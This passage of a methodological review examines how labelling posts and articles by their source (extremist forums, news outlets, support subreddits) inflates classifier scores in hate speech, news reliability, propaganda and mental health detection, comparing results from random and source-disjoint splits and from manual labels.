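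A high AUC is also not enough for every purpose. Yoder and colleagues intend the classifier to measure how common the ideology is on a platform. In the Siegel set, fewer than two posts in 100 are positive, so if a classifier caught 80% of them and wrongly flagged 15% of the rest, only one in eleven of its flags would be correct. They note that precision on the Rieger and Siegel sets leaves particular room for improvement.

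### Anti-racist texts and HateCheck

Hate speech classifiers often treat any mention of a minority as hateful. To counter this, Yoder and colleagues included anti-racist texts, which mention the same groups as white supremacist texts but describe them positively. They measured the effect with sentences from *HateCheck*, a test suite by Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020).

Röttger and colleagues built their test suite because a classifier can score well on held-out data by using simple decision rules. They interviewed 21 employees of 16 organisations that work on online hate, and wrote 29 tests, each for one kind of sentence. Eighteen tests contain hateful sentences, such as "I hate immigrants", and the other eleven contain harmless sentences that resemble them, such as "I love immigrants". Five annotators checked every sentence, and the final suite has 3,728 sentences. The suite exposed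 large gaps in existing classifiers. For example, two BERT models recognised only about 12% of negated hateful statements as harmless, such as a sentence saying that no member of a group deserves to die.

Yoder and colleagues tested their classifiers on 762 harmless sentences that mention racial, ethnic, gender or sexual identities. A classifier trained with only neutral texts in the negative class got 60.5% of them right. One trained with anti-racist texts as well, and about the same total number of negative examples, got 69.2% right, but its mean AUC on the four manually labelled test sets was lower, at 82.8 compared with 84.3.

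None of the 762 sentences is hateful, so a program that never flagged anything would get all of them right. The commercial filter SiftNinja came close to this in HateCheck, where it was right on every neutral sentence about a minority group but recognised only 7.9% of the sentences that openly expressed hatred of one. The improvement from 60.5% to 69.2% could therefore mean that the classifier understands such mentions better, or only that it flags fewer of them. The small fall in AUC suggests that it did not simply stop detecting the ideology, but testing on hateful sentences too would have distinguished the two explanations. Even the better classifier wrongly flagged about 235 of the 762 sentences.

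### What the tests leave open

Yoder and colleagues argue that a score on held-out source labels may overestimate performance, so they do not report one. Their paper supports the warning but does not measure the size of the overestimate. They probably had such a score, because they chose the best version of each model by its AUC on a development set made up of 10% of the data, held back from training.

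In their reading of the topics, the six they kept had average scores of 0.55, 0.52, 0.20, 0.20, 0.17 and 0.15. At most 77.5% of a topic's posts can have scored 1 if the average is 0.55, and at most 57.5% if it is 0.15. If the six topics have equal weight, no more than about 65% of the posts were clearly supremacist, so α is at least 0.35. The earlier formula then puts the ceiling for a detector without platform cues at about 0.825, for both AUC and balanced accuracy, even if every negative text is clean. A held-out AUC of 0.95 would therefore have shown that the classifier was using something other than the ideology to identify the source. The ceiling is a rough estimate, since it rests on about 20 posts per topic and counts undecided posts as lacking the ideology.

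The matching also leaves platform cues in place. All the forum posts in the supremacist corpus come from 4chan, Stormfront and Iron March, while those in the other class all come from Reddit. Yoder and colleagues give this same contrast between 4chan and Reddit as their example of the danger. Length may be another cue. The supremacist texts average 90 words, the neutral ones 54 and the anti-racist ones 64, and the paper mentions removing short posts only for the supremacist corpus.

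The contrast reappears in one of the test sets, because the Rieger posts come from 4chan, 8chan and Reddit. Suppose that 3,400 of the 5,141 posts come from 4chan and 8chan, and that these contain 330 of the 366 positives. A model that flagged every post from those two boards and none from Reddit would have an AUC of 63 without detecting the ideology itself. The real score of 87.8 is far higher, so the classifier must also be using the posts' content, but platform cues may have contributed to it. Scoring each community separately would have shown whether they did.

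Pooling can cause the same problem when every label is manual. Saleh and colleagues combined their tweets with hand-labelled Stormfront sentences from *Hate Speech Dataset from a White Supremacy Forum* (de Gibert, Perez and colleagues, 2018). Only 1,196 of the 10,944 Stormfront sentences are hateful, compared with 1,100 of the 1,999 tweets. To balance the classes, Saleh and colleagues drew 2,294 negatives at random. About 92% of these would have come from Stormfront, but only about half of the positives did. A classifier that labelled every tweet supremacist and every Stormfront sentence harmless would be right about 70% of the time. Their neural network, trained on word patterns, had an AUC of 0.71 on the Stormfront sentences, 0.62 on the tweets and 0.75 on the combined set. Platform cues would produce such a rise, but the larger, more balanced training set might also have caused it, and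 a simpler model showed no rise.

The Saleh tweets also have unreliable labels. Three crowd workers read each tweet, and the majority decided its label. They disagreed most often about whether a tweet was neutral or implicitly supremacist. For example, two workers labeled a tweet about immigration radically changing a country's population as supremacist, and the third labeled it neutral. Agreement was only 0.11. Wrong labels in a test set pull the AUC of any good classifier towards 50, which probably explains why every model does badly on these tweets. Differences of a few points between models on them therefore mean little. Agreement can be higher, since annotators of the Stormfront sentences, who could choose to read the surrounding text, reached about 0.61, although they were looking for hate speech rather than an ideology.

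The Siegel set has a different weakness, a test portion with only about 51 supremacist tweets. A score of 90 on it has a margin of error of about six points either way. The source-label model scored 90.3 on that portion and 87.3 in the transfer test, with the same training data. The 2.6-point lead of manual labels on this set is therefore well within the noise. All the results come from single training runs.

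Yoder and colleagues chose six topics because that number gave the best results on the test sets, so the source-label model's scores are probably a little too high. This is unlikely to explain leads as large as the 16 points on the Saleh tweets in the transfer test.

### Extremism research since 2023

Some later studies still used whole communities as examples of extremism. *Unifying the Extremes* (Lahnala, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2025) compared general Reddit posts with posts from Stormfront and three incel subreddits, and with quotations from Islamic State magazines. No one labelled the posts by hand. The researchers kept Stormfront's Lounge and its section for women, where ordinary chat is likely.

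Instead of training a classifier to separate the communities, the researchers measured how closely each post resembled 89 statements from psychological questionnaires, on subjects such as authoritarianism and support for violence, and reduced the results to 11 traits. A forum's quotation layout affects this measure less than it would affect a classifier trained to recognise the forum. The researchers also predicted which Reddit users would later join an incel community, with an AUC of about 0.9 three to four months in advance. The community is the correct label for that task because joining it is the event they were predicting, but the result does not show that every post by a member is extremist.

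Other researchers use extremist forums as a source of text but not of labels. *FASCIST-O-METER* (2025) uses posts from neo-fascist forums that people annotated before any classifier was trained. De Kock and colleagues first taught a network the vocabulary of Stormfront and an incel forum by training it to predict hidden words in 19.4 million posts. They then trained it on a separate set of posts that annotators had rated for how radical they were and how urgently they called for action. F1 averaged over the classes rose by 3.6% and 5.2% on the two tasks. The forum's name never served as a label, so the training did not reward the network for recognising the forum. The network improved even when the vocabulary came from a forum with an unrelated ideology.

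Collecting posts by keyword avoids relying on a list of forums but introduces its own bias. Dong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Large Language Models for Online Extremism Research*, searched for far-right and far-left terms and labelled the posts by hand. They point out that a search can pick up a news headline about the Islamic State as easily as its propaganda, and that a fixed list of terms covers only part of what extremists discuss. On their labels, the best GPT models, which received only instructions, beat the best BERT models.

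Nikolaev and Mattheis also didn't train a classifier on source labels when they searched a language model's training data for extremist documents. They told their models to judge only the content and ignore the source. The study therefore can't be used to measure how much source labels inflate a score, but it shows how poorly a list of domains would cover extremist text on the open web.

Based on the documents that passed both their automatic checks and Mattheis's reading, the researchers estimate that about one document in 2,000 contains extremist narratives or hate speech. The 16 documents that Mattheis confirmed all came from different domains. Most of the openly extremist sites supplied only one document to the sample of 200,000, while message board comments and information sites supplied more. Few documents were confirmed, but the results suggest that a classifier that had only learned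 to recognise Stormfront or 4chan would miss much of this material.

The list also includes an archive where the journalism collective Unicorn Riot publishes leaked chats from extremist groups. Someone labelling domains could reasonably call it an anti-extremist site, and every leaked chat on it would then count as harmless. Yoder and colleagues took their Patriot Front messages from a leak by the same collective and labelled them white supremacist.

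## How large is the error when news articles are labelled by their outlet?

Researchers have measured this error in two ways. Some keep whole outlets out of the training data and compare the score on those outlets with the score on a random split. Nobody has to read the articles, but the test still uses outlet labels, so it measures only how much a classifier depends on having seen an outlet before. Accuracy on unseen outlets has fallen by 10 to 43 points. Other researchers ask people to read articles and compare their judgements with the outlet labels, which also shows how many labels are wrong.

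### Satire

Satire is the simplest case, because hardly any outlet labels are wrong when satirical websites publish satire and news agencies don't. For *Detecting Satire in the News with Machine Learning* (2018), Stöckl collected 63,868 German articles from three regular news publishers, including Reuters, and four satirical ones, including Der Postillon. Stöckl deleted publisher marks, author names and footers before training a linear classifier, which gives every word and word pair a weight.

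On a random split, Stöckl's classifier made 53 errors in 12,774 articles, an accuracy of 99.6% and an F1 of 0.969. Stöckl then removed the newspaper Kleine Zeitung and the satirical site Die Tagespresse from the training data and tested on their 4,491 articles. The classifier made about 530 errors, and accuracy fell to 88.2% and F1 to 0.763.

Most of the articles are regular news, so labelling every article "regular" would score 93.1% on the random split and 74.8% on the two unseen publishers. Balanced accuracy, calculated from the published results, falls from 97.6% on the random split to 83.8% on the unseen publishers. Some of what the classifier learned therefore carries over to new publishers, but much less than the random split suggested. The unseen test set has only one publisher per class, so the fall could have been very different with another pair.

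### Unreliable news

In *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison with many more outlets. They used the 2018 version of NELA, a collection of about 713,000 articles from news sites. Each article has its site's reliability label from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news media. The researchers sampled equal numbers of reliable and unreliable articles, so guessing would score 50%. For the source-disjoint split, they randomly divided the sites into training, development and test groups five times.

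They tested logistic regression, a simple model that weights words, and RoBERTa, a refined version of BERT. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Text it reads | Random split | Source-disjoint split (mean) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | title | 77.5 | 67.2 | 4.1 |
| RoBERTa | title | 85.2 | 70.4 | 4.3 |
| RoBERTa | title and article | 96.9 | 80.4 | 11.9 |

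The best model's error rate rose from 3% to 20%. Models that did better on the random split lost more accuracy, with falls of 10, 15 and 17 points. Much of the drop is probably due to models memorising sites, since RoBERTa still reached 95% accuracy on a random split with the labels shuffled among the sites.

The five source-disjoint runs of the best model ranged from below 60% to above 90%. A team that ran only one could have concluded that the classifier was barely better than guessing, or that it worked almost as well on new sites as on old ones. Even the mean of 80.4% has a standard error of about five points.

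Zhou and colleagues suspected that a new site is easy to classify if it resembles a training site with the same label. For each test site, they divided the distance to the nearest training site with the opposite label by the distance to the nearest one with the same label. This ratio was about twice as high for the ten sites with the best accuracy as for the ten with the worst. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because they measured the distances in RoBERTa's internal representation of the articles. If the network places a site near training sites with the right label, it will classify that site correctly almost by definition. But the explanation is plausible, and Zhou and colleagues therefore expect results at the lower end of the range for newly founded unreliable sites, which are likely to differ from the old ones.

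They also checked whether the models were memorising news events, since several sites often report the same story on the same day. They trained on articles from 2018 and tested on each month of 2019. Accuracy did not clearly decline in later months, so memorising events seems to matter much less than memorising sites.

Both the 96.9% and the 80.4% measure agreement with site labels. One article in the collection reports that the politician Roy Moore was suing the comedian Sacha Baron Cohen. It resembles what the BBC published that day, but its label is "unreliable" because it comes from the Daily Mail, which Media Bias/Fact Check rates low for factual reporting. If a classifier calls the article reliable, that counts as an error.

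Site labels are the right ones when the aim is to rate sites instead of articles. A moderator can block known unreliable sites with a list and needs a classifier only for new ones. When the researchers combined the predictions for each site's articles by vote, RoBERTa got 85.1% of unseen sites right, compared with 69.3% for always choosing the more common label. It did worse on sites with fewer than 100 articles, and new sites are likely to be that small.

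### Political leaning

The largest fall comes from a dataset labelled by article rather than by outlet. Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues (2020), in *We Can Detect Your Bias*, downloaded 34,737 articles from AllSides, a website that presents left, centre and right coverage of the same event and labels each article individually. The articles come from 73 outlets and cover 109 topics.

The comparison of the two splits is unusually clean because both use the same 1,200 test articles, 100 from each of 12 outlets. In the source-disjoint version, the researchers dropped the other 5,470 articles from those outlets and trained on articles from other outlets. In the random version, they returned the 5,470 articles to the training and validation pool. They also removed author and outlet names from the texts.

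| Model | Accuracy, outlets seen in training | Accuracy, outlets not seen |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM (an older type of neural network) | 66.2 | 32.3 |
| BERT | 79.8 | 36.8 |
| Always the commonest class | 41.7 | 41.7 |

BERT does worse on unseen outlets than a program that always gives the same answer, and not much better than random guessing among three classes, which would score 33.3%.

Labelling the articles one by one did not help because only 1,080 of them, or 3.1%, received a label different from their outlet's. A program that labelled each article from its outlet alone would therefore be right 96.9% of the time. A network that can recognise outlets gains little accuracy by learning anything else, so in practice these manual labels train a classifier much as source labels would.

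The 97% agreement is a little suspicious and hard to reconcile with what readers found in other newspapers, described below. AllSides picks articles to represent each side of a story, so it probably seldom includes an outlet's atypical articles. Raters who know where an article appeared may also judge it by the outlet's reputation, though the blind surveys that Baly and colleagues describe as part of the process should limit this.

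The size of the fall that Baly and colleagues found depends heavily on their 12 test outlets. Each outlet accounts for 8.3 points of accuracy, so a network that mistakes one unfamiliar outlet for a familiar one of a different leaning can lose eight points. They also trained each model only once. *Learning Unbiased News Article Representations* (Kamal, Hartford and colleagues, 2023) used a version of the data with 37,554 articles from 389 outlets and drew 7% of the outlets at random for the test. Its BERT classifier scored 74.9% on a random split and 51.6% on unseen outlets. This 23-point fall is about half as large as the one that Baly and colleagues found.

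Kamal and colleagues also trained a classifier on the outlets' Wikipedia pages instead of their articles. It scored 56.2% on the unseen outlets, higher than the classifier trained on articles. This makes sense if the label mostly reflects the outlet, since an encyclopedia entry describes an outlet more directly than a single news story does.

*Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts* (2025) tests several networks by training each on one dataset of political texts and scoring it on the others. After training on the AllSides articles, BERT scored 64.8 on that dataset and averaged 39.6 on the others. POLITICS, a version of RoBERTa for political text, scored 81.3 and averaged 51. These drops can't be attributed to outlets alone, because the kinds of text and the meaning of "left" and "right" may also differ between datasets.

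### How many outlet labels are wrong?

The share of wrong labels depends on the target concept, even for the same articles. For the French news corpus introduced earlier, Faye and colleagues describe an annotation in which people read articles from propaganda outlets and mainstream ones. The annotators found false information in up to 30% of the propaganda-outlet articles and in none of the mainstream ones. They judged about 70% of the propaganda-outlet articles subjective, and 20% of the mainstream ones.

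A team that used the outlet as a label for false information would therefore have contamination rates of about α = 0.7 and β = 0. By the formula given earlier, no classifier without platform cues could exceed a balanced accuracy of 65% on the outlet labels. For subjective writing, the rates are α = 0.3 and β = 0.2, and the ceiling is 75%.

The error is larger for the Dutch newspapers in DpgMedia2019. *Using Publisher Partisanship for Partisan News Detection* (Yeh, 2019), a master's thesis on the same data, reports the readers' verdicts by newspaper. Readers judged 201 of the 766 articles partisan, or 26%. The highest share for any newspaper was 41%, so α is at least 0.59 whichever newspapers count as partisan. The four newspapers with more than 100 rated articles all had shares between 24% and 29%. A newspaper's partisanship score had a correlation of only 0.21 with its share of partisan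 articles, so the labels carried very little information about the articles. The readers' own labels are noisy, with an agreement of 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance, and this noise would hide some of the real differences between newspapers.

Yeh trained classifiers on these newspaper labels and, separately, on 300,000 outlet-labelled articles from the SemEval-2019 competition on hyperpartisan news. On held-out articles with outlet labels, some models reached an F1 of 85% to 90%. On articles that people had labelled, the best F1 was 63% for the SemEval data and 49% for the Dutch newspapers.

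These figures overstate the fall somewhat. Half of the held-out articles were partisan, compared with 37% and 26% in the manually labelled test sets, and a smaller partisan share lowers F1 even for an equally good classifier. Always answering "partisan" gives an F1 of 67% on the held-out data, but only 54% and 42% on the two test sets. Even so, the best classifiers beat that baseline by only nine and seven points on the test sets.

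The Dutch test articles come from the same 11 newspapers as the training articles, so the low score can't be due to unseen outlets and is probably due to wrong labels. On the SemEval articles, Yeh got about the same F1 from 5,000 training articles as from 300,000. Classifiers trained on the much smaller sets of manually labelled articles had an F1 about 10 points higher on average.

### SemEval-2019: 754,000 articles against 645

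The competition is the largest comparison of the two kinds of label. Kiesel and colleagues started from two lists of partisan news publishers, one by journalists at BuzzFeed News and one by Media Bias/Fact Check. The lists disagreed on only nine publishers, which the organisers removed. They downloaded 754,000 articles from the remaining 383 publishers and gave each article its publisher's label. Half of the articles came from hyperpartisan publishers, with equal numbers from the left and the right.

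For the manual set, three people rated each article on a five-point scale from no hyperpartisan content to extreme hyperpartisan content. The organisers dropped articles with low agreement or an average of "not sure", which left 1,273. They gave the teams 645 for training and kept 628 hidden for the test. Agreement on the final set was moderate, at 0.5. In both datasets, no publisher appears in both the training and the test articles.

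The table lists the winner on each test set and the five teams that the organisers say trained only on the publisher-labelled articles. The teams took their names from fictional journalists. Ranks are in brackets.

| Team | Approach | Accuracy on manual labels | Accuracy on publisher labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bertha von Suttner | trained on the 645 manually labelled articles | 0.822 (1) | 0.643 (8) |
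| Tintin | optimised for publisher labels | 0.656 (27) | 0.706 (1) |
| Pistachon | publisher labels only | 0.729 (20) | 0.608 (15) |
| Joseph Rouletabille | publisher labels only | 0.725 (21) | 0.680 (2) |
| Xenophilius Lovegood | publisher labels only | 0.675 (25) | 0.663 (4) |
| Peter Brinkmann | publisher labels only | 0.602 (32) | 0.497 (28) |
| Kit Kittredge | publisher labels only | 0.578 (35) | – |

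The best of the five teams that relied on publisher labels finished nine points behind the winner, although it had access to about a thousand times as many articles. The winning team tried adding the large dataset but found no way to benefit from it. Like the winner, the teams in second and third place trained on the 645 articles. Only the third-place team also used the large set, to pick out telling phrases.

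The publisher labels did not inflate the scores here. Of the 28 teams with results on both test sets, 24 had higher accuracy on the manual labels, probably because the training and test sets shared no publishers, so teams could not gain points by recognising publishers they had trained on. The publisher-labelled test set still contained wrong labels, which probably help to explain why the systems ranked so differently on the two test sets.

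Kiesel and colleagues suggest that the large dataset failed because publisher labels are wrong for the most useful training examples. These are the exceptions, such as a balanced article from a hyperpartisan publisher or a hyperpartisan article from a mainstream one, because only they separate the features of hyperpartisan writing from those of a publisher's style. The organisers had expected the amount of data to outweigh these errors, and concluded that it would be better to label more articles individually.

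They offer this as a conjecture, and the two datasets differ in other ways. For example, Yeh found that the publisher-labelled articles average 805 words and the manually labelled ones 547. But teams that tried to remove wrong labels did fairly well. Three of them trained a model on the manually labelled articles, ran it on the publisher-labelled ones, and discarded those where it disagreed with the publisher's label. They came 6th, 11th and 16th on the manual labels, ahead of all five teams in the table that used only publisher labels.

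### Propaganda

Early propaganda classifiers had the same problem. According to a survey by Da San Martino and colleagues, the researchers who built the TSHP-17 corpus in 2017 found that their classifier did well only on articles from sources it had trained on. The corpus has 22,580 articles but only 11 sources, two of them propagandist. A larger corpus from 2019, QProp, has 51,294 articles from 104 outlets, ten of them propagandist. The researchers who built it found that models with richer representations of the text were more likely to learn the source, which is consistent with the results of Zhou and colleagues.

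In *Cross-Domain Learning for Classifying Propaganda in Online Contents*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers on 7,798 news articles labelled by outlet and tested them on 7,876 sentences labelled by hand, half of them propaganda. Logistic regression had an F1 of 0.93 on held-out articles but 0.62 on the sentences, where flagging every sentence would have given 0.67. Their own model, which learns to rank pairs of texts, scored 0.68 by flagging nearly every sentence, catching 95% of the propaganda with a precision of 53%.

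Outlet labels only partly explain the low F1, because sentences are also harder to judge than whole articles. Logistic regression reached an F1 of only 0.68 even when Wang and colleagues trained and tested it on manually labelled sentences.

Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *SWARM*, tested how well an outlet's reputation predicts what a document says, without using a trained classifier. They listed 20 recurring narratives of Russian propaganda, such as the claim that sanctions against Russia mainly harm Europe, turned them into queries in nine languages, and sent these to four search engines in January 2024. Trained annotators read a sample of the results and decided whether each document supported the narrative. Of the 2,183 documents in the final dataset, 388 (18%) did.

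The researchers compared these judgements with a blocklist, merged from four public lists of propaganda websites, which marks a document as propaganda if its domain is on the list. The blocklist had a precision of 43% and a recall of 35%, for an F1 of 0.39. Flagging every document would give an F1 of 0.30. From the published figures, the blocklist's accuracy works out to about 80%, slightly less than the 82% of a program that never flags anything.

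It missed 251 supporting documents, 69% of which were on the sites of mainstream news outlets, governments, international organisations or fact-checkers. One was a commentary in the German daily taz, which argued that sanctions fail to hurt Russia and backfire on Europe. F1 also varied widely by language, at 0.64 in Russian, 0.07 in German and 0.04 in Hindi.

These figures imply contamination rates of about α = 0.57 and β = 0.13. If a team used the blocklist to label training data, a perfect detector that used no platform cues would have a balanced accuracy of only about 65% on those labels.

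The estimate of α is probably too high for propaganda in general. Annotators judged each document only on the narrative its search query came from, so an article on a Russian state site that pushed a different narrative counted as a false alarm. The documents are also search results for loaded topics, not a random sample of what each site publishes. The missed documents are harder to dismiss, because a broader definition of propaganda would only add to them. Agreement between annotators was 0.54, so some individual labels are debatable.

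### Language models and outlets they already know

Most of these experiments used classifiers trained on labelled articles. Tonneau and colleagues also gave the blocklist's documents to four large language models, which worked from instructions alone. The language models' F1 scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.71, compared with 0.47 to 0.51 for three classifiers trained on the manual labels. The trained classifiers read only the beginning of each document and had only 388 positive examples, so more labels might close some of the gap.

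The smaller models' most common error was to treat a document about a narrative as support for it. For example, they flagged factual reports on Russia's law against "gay propaganda". The human annotators tended to make the same mistake. When two of them disagreed, the third decided that the document did not support the narrative in 62% of cases.

Language models pose a different problem because they may have picked up outlets' reputations from their training data. *The explanation makes sense* (2026), a study of how people and GPT models judge news together, used the AllSides articles and withheld the outlet's name for this reason. That helps only if the model can't tell the outlet from the text, and even BERT could identify the right outlet out of 73 for 80% of those articles.

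A source-disjoint split can't solve this, because researchers can't keep the *New York Times* out of the training data of a model that someone else has already trained. *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs* (2025) hints at the effect: language models that rated whole outlets were more accurate on popular and American outlets than on obscure, new or foreign ones. A test on well-known outlets may therefore overstate how well a language model judges articles from a site absent from its training data.

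## Does the same failure appear in mental health classifiers?

Yes, mental health classifiers often score nearly perfectly on held-out posts and much lower on other platforms or on diagnosed patients. The cause is harder to isolate than with news outlets because a mental health label usually describes the writer, not the text. A post in r/depression may come from someone with depression, a worried parent or a person having a bad week, and a reader can't always tell which.

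### Labels from support forums

Mental health researchers also usually label posts by source, treating those from support forums such as r/depression or r/SuicideWatch as positive examples. Hasan and Saquer collected 144,000 Reddit posts from such forums and from neutral ones on subjects like sports, travel and politics.

The two groups of forums differ in more than mental health. Support posts average 36 pronouns and control posts 12, and 3% of support posts contain a link, compared with 26% of control posts. A classifier that separates people telling their own story from people sharing news would therefore get most posts right without detecting any disorder.

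The best F1 was 99.54% on held-out posts from the training subreddits and 95.96% on five unseen subreddits. The classifier clearly works on subreddits it wasn't trained on, and it handles two new conditions, borderline personality disorder and social anxiety. But the unseen posts come from the same website and get their labels by the same rule, and the controls are r/travel and r/geopolitics. The control group has no posts about grief, divorce or exam nerves, the kind a screening tool would find hardest.

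One of the unseen positive subreddits is r/offmychest, where people vent about all sorts of things. If the external set has equal classes and its three support forums contributed equally, the classifier must have flagged at least three quarters of the r/offmychest posts, and all of those flags are correct under the source label. Hasan and Saquer selected posts by disclosures of a condition, which may have removed much of the ordinary venting, so the number of mistaken flags is unknown.

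Their bipolar dataset allows a rough version of the ceiling check described earlier. Two people read about 1,000 posts and marked those with signs such as extreme mood swings. The readers' kappas were 0.83 and 0.875, presumably for each reader's agreement with the source labels, which would mean they matched about 92% and 94% of the labels. The classifiers reached an F1 of about 98%, so they predicted the subreddit better than people looking for symptoms. The classifiers may have used a legitimate clue missing from the readers' short instructions, such as a drug name. They may also have used links, which are eleven times as common in the negative posts.

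### A claim that the model ignores the platform

Ajayi, Kachweka and colleagues (2025), in *A Machine Learning Approach for Detection of Mental Health Conditions and Cyberbullying*, trained classifiers to sort posts into ten classes. The six mental health classes come mostly from Reddit and the four cyberbullying classes from Twitter. Their best model, with an accuracy of 0.92, was MentalBERT, a version of BERT with extra training on Reddit's mental health forums.

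They argue that the classifier's errors refute the idea that it relies on platform cues. It classified only 123 of 5,311 mental health posts as cyberbullying, and only 10 of 689 cyberbullying posts as mental health. But a classifier that only told Reddit from Twitter would also make few errors of this kind, as would one that understood both subjects perfectly. Testing the classifier on bullying posts from Reddit and depression posts from Twitter would separate the two explanations.

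Ajayi and colleagues also note that the model tends to confuse anxiety with stress. This is better evidence, because the anxiety posts come from Facebook and Twitter and the stress posts from Reddit, so a model that recognised only the platform would have told them apart. However, the test set has only 80 anxiety posts and 50 stress posts.

The error analysis also misses the most likely shortcut, which is telling subreddits apart. The suicidal and non-suicidal classes make up 5,106 of the 6,000 test posts. Their source dataset takes distress posts from r/SuicideWatch and r/depression, and ordinary posts from r/teenagers. Ajayi and colleagues count all of these as mental health posts, so a model that had only learned to recognise r/teenagers would make no errors between their two groups. One of the ten most characteristic words of the non-suicidal class is "filler", which users probably typed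 to pad out short posts. Ajayi and colleagues did not test the model on other platforms.

### Testing on other platforms

Pall and Yadav (2026) did run such a test in *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing*. They trained four networks to sort posts into normal, depression, anxiety and stress, using 35,556 posts from a public collection on the data-sharing site Kaggle that Ajayi and colleagues also used. They tested the networks on 7,620 held-out posts from the collection, 6,257 Reddit comments and 2,883 tweets. They then trained each network further (fine-tuning) on 625 of the Reddit comments or 286 of the tweets and tested it on the rest.

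The table gives ROC AUC, averaged over the four classes.

| Model | Held-out posts | Reddit | Twitter | Reddit, fine-tuned | Twitter, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.984 | 0.645 | 0.596 | 0.819 | 0.770 |
| RoBERTa | 0.987 | 0.637 | 0.603 | 0.862 | 0.805 |
| Emotion-DistilRoBERTa | 0.983 | 0.685 | 0.611 | 0.846 | 0.961 |
| GoEmotions-RoBERTa | 0.985 | 0.703 | 0.605 | 0.925 | 0.822 |

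The last model was trained on the collection the Reddit comments come from, so its Reddit scores are not a fair test. The other three scored 0.64 to 0.69 on Reddit and 0.60 to 0.61 on Twitter. The four models classified 41% to 47% of the tweets correctly, while always answering "normal" would have been correct for 43.6%.

The models were also far too confident. Their confidence differed from their accuracy by about 6 percentage points on average on the held-out posts, and by 50 to 54 on Twitter. Pall and Yadav corrected most of this with temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. The correction hardly changed the AUC because it leaves the ranking of posts almost the same. Fine-tuning on the same few hundred posts raised the AUC by 0.216 on average, or 0.197 without the largest gain, but Pall and Yadav ran it only once per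 model and platform.

### Platform, label definition and length

The Reddit comments and tweets differ from the training posts in more than their platform, and the fall in AUC combines several effects.

Their labels record emotions instead. Annotators had marked the Reddit comments as expressing sadness, fear, anger and so on, and Pall and Yadav converted these emotions into conditions. Sadness, grief, remorse and disappointment became depression, fear and nervousness became anxiety, and anger and annoyance became stress. A comment regretting a lost football match would therefore be labelled as depression, and a perfect detector of clinical depression would do badly on this test.

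Pall and Yadav repeated the analysis with three other groupings of the classes and found much the same fall. They concluded that the label conversion was not the cause, but that doesn't follow, because the groupings only merge classes and don't replace the emotion labels with judgements about mental health. The simplest grouping, for example, counts every sad, fearful or angry post as a mental health condition.

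Some results suggest that the label definition matters a lot. On Reddit, the two models previously trained on emotions had AUCs of 0.73 and 0.76 for "stress", while BERT and RoBERTa had 0.64 and 0.62. A model already trained to recognise emotions also gained the most from fine-tuning, from 0.61 to 0.96 on just 286 tweets. It probably had to learn little more than which emotion now went with which condition, and it may have seen similar tweets before. The average gain of 0.216 therefore measures adaptation to new labels as well as to a new platform.

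The training posts are also longer, averaging 118 words, compared with 13.5 for the Reddit comments and 19 for the tweets. The models read only the first 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each post, so the difference in what they saw was smaller. Still, 13 words give a classifier little to work with on any platform.

The 0.98 on held-out posts may be too high. According to Ajayi and colleagues, the anxiety posts in this collection came from Facebook and Twitter, and the stress posts came from Reddit. Pall and Yadav used a random split, so a network could have raised its score by recognising the platform.

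They also compared the ten words that most influenced each model for each class. In 14 of 16 cases, the lists for the Kaggle posts and the tweets shared no words. This is weak evidence of platform cues, since each list comes from only 200 posts, and short tweets contain different words from long personal accounts anyway.

Other researchers have found that classifiers perform worse on a new platform even when the task doesn't switch from conditions to emotions. Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze (2020), in *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?*, trained classifiers to detect depression in individuals and moved them between several platforms. Performance dropped substantially, and they also identified confounding factors that can make researchers overestimate performance. The depression classifiers in *Comparative Analysis of Neural Network Architectures* also did consistently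 worse on other platforms, though the best had an AUC of 0.962 on its own.

Few studies are designed to reveal such a loss. A review of depression-detection studies found 32 that used X (formerly Twitter) and only eight that combined data from several platforms, according to Northeastern Global News' *Key biases in AI models used for detecting depression on social media*.

### Proxy labels and diagnosed patients

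Testing on another platform still leaves open whether the labels are right. Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, checked this for schizophrenia, using patients whom clinicians had diagnosed. They compared three kinds of cheap label, or proxy, all from Twitter:

- Affiliation: 861 people who followed the account of a support organisation for people with schizophrenia and their carers. This is closest to a source label.
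- Self-report: 412 people who had tweeted that they had a diagnosis.
- Appraised self-report: 153 people whose statements two psychiatrists had read and judged genuine.

They trained one classifier on each group, together with matched Twitter users who had never mentioned schizophrenia. They trained a fourth on 68 diagnosed patients and 46 healthy volunteers, and tested all four on another 20 patients and 9 healthy volunteers. The classifiers used common words and phrases and a psychological word list.

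| Training label | ROC AUC in cross-validation | ROC AUC on patients and volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliation | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Self-report | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| Appraised self-report | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Clinical diagnosis | 0.76 | 0.82 |

The affiliation classifier did best in cross-validation, where researchers repeatedly train on part of the data and test on the rest, and worst on the patients. Its AUC of 0.20 on the patients and healthy volunteers was well below chance, meaning that it usually ranked a volunteer above a patient. It flagged only two of the 20 patients but five of the nine volunteers.

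Its word weights explain why. Words such as "help", "illness" and "stigma" counted as signs of schizophrenia, and swear words counted against it. People who follow a support organisation include carers, clinicians and campaigners, who often write about mental health. The patients seldom did, and some swore a lot. The classifier also flagged as a patient one healthy volunteer who had joked about being mentally ill for using a phone in day mode. Ernala and colleagues concluded that the proxy classifiers had learned how people talk when they discuss the illness openly and look for support.

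But the test included only 29 people, so the margin of error on these AUCs is roughly 0.2 either way. The AUC of 0.20 is probably a real reversal, but 0.38 and 0.51 can't be distinguished from each other or from chance.

The platform changed here as well. The proxy classifiers were trained on tweets, but 99% of the posts from patients and volunteers came from Facebook. To justify pooling the two platforms, Ernala and colleagues compared average word representations. They found a similarity of 0.98 for the patients and 0.84 for the volunteers, where 1 is identical, and called this equivalent. But when the support account's followers scored 0.907 against the patients on a similar measure, Ernala and colleagues treated that as evidence of a shift between the datasets.

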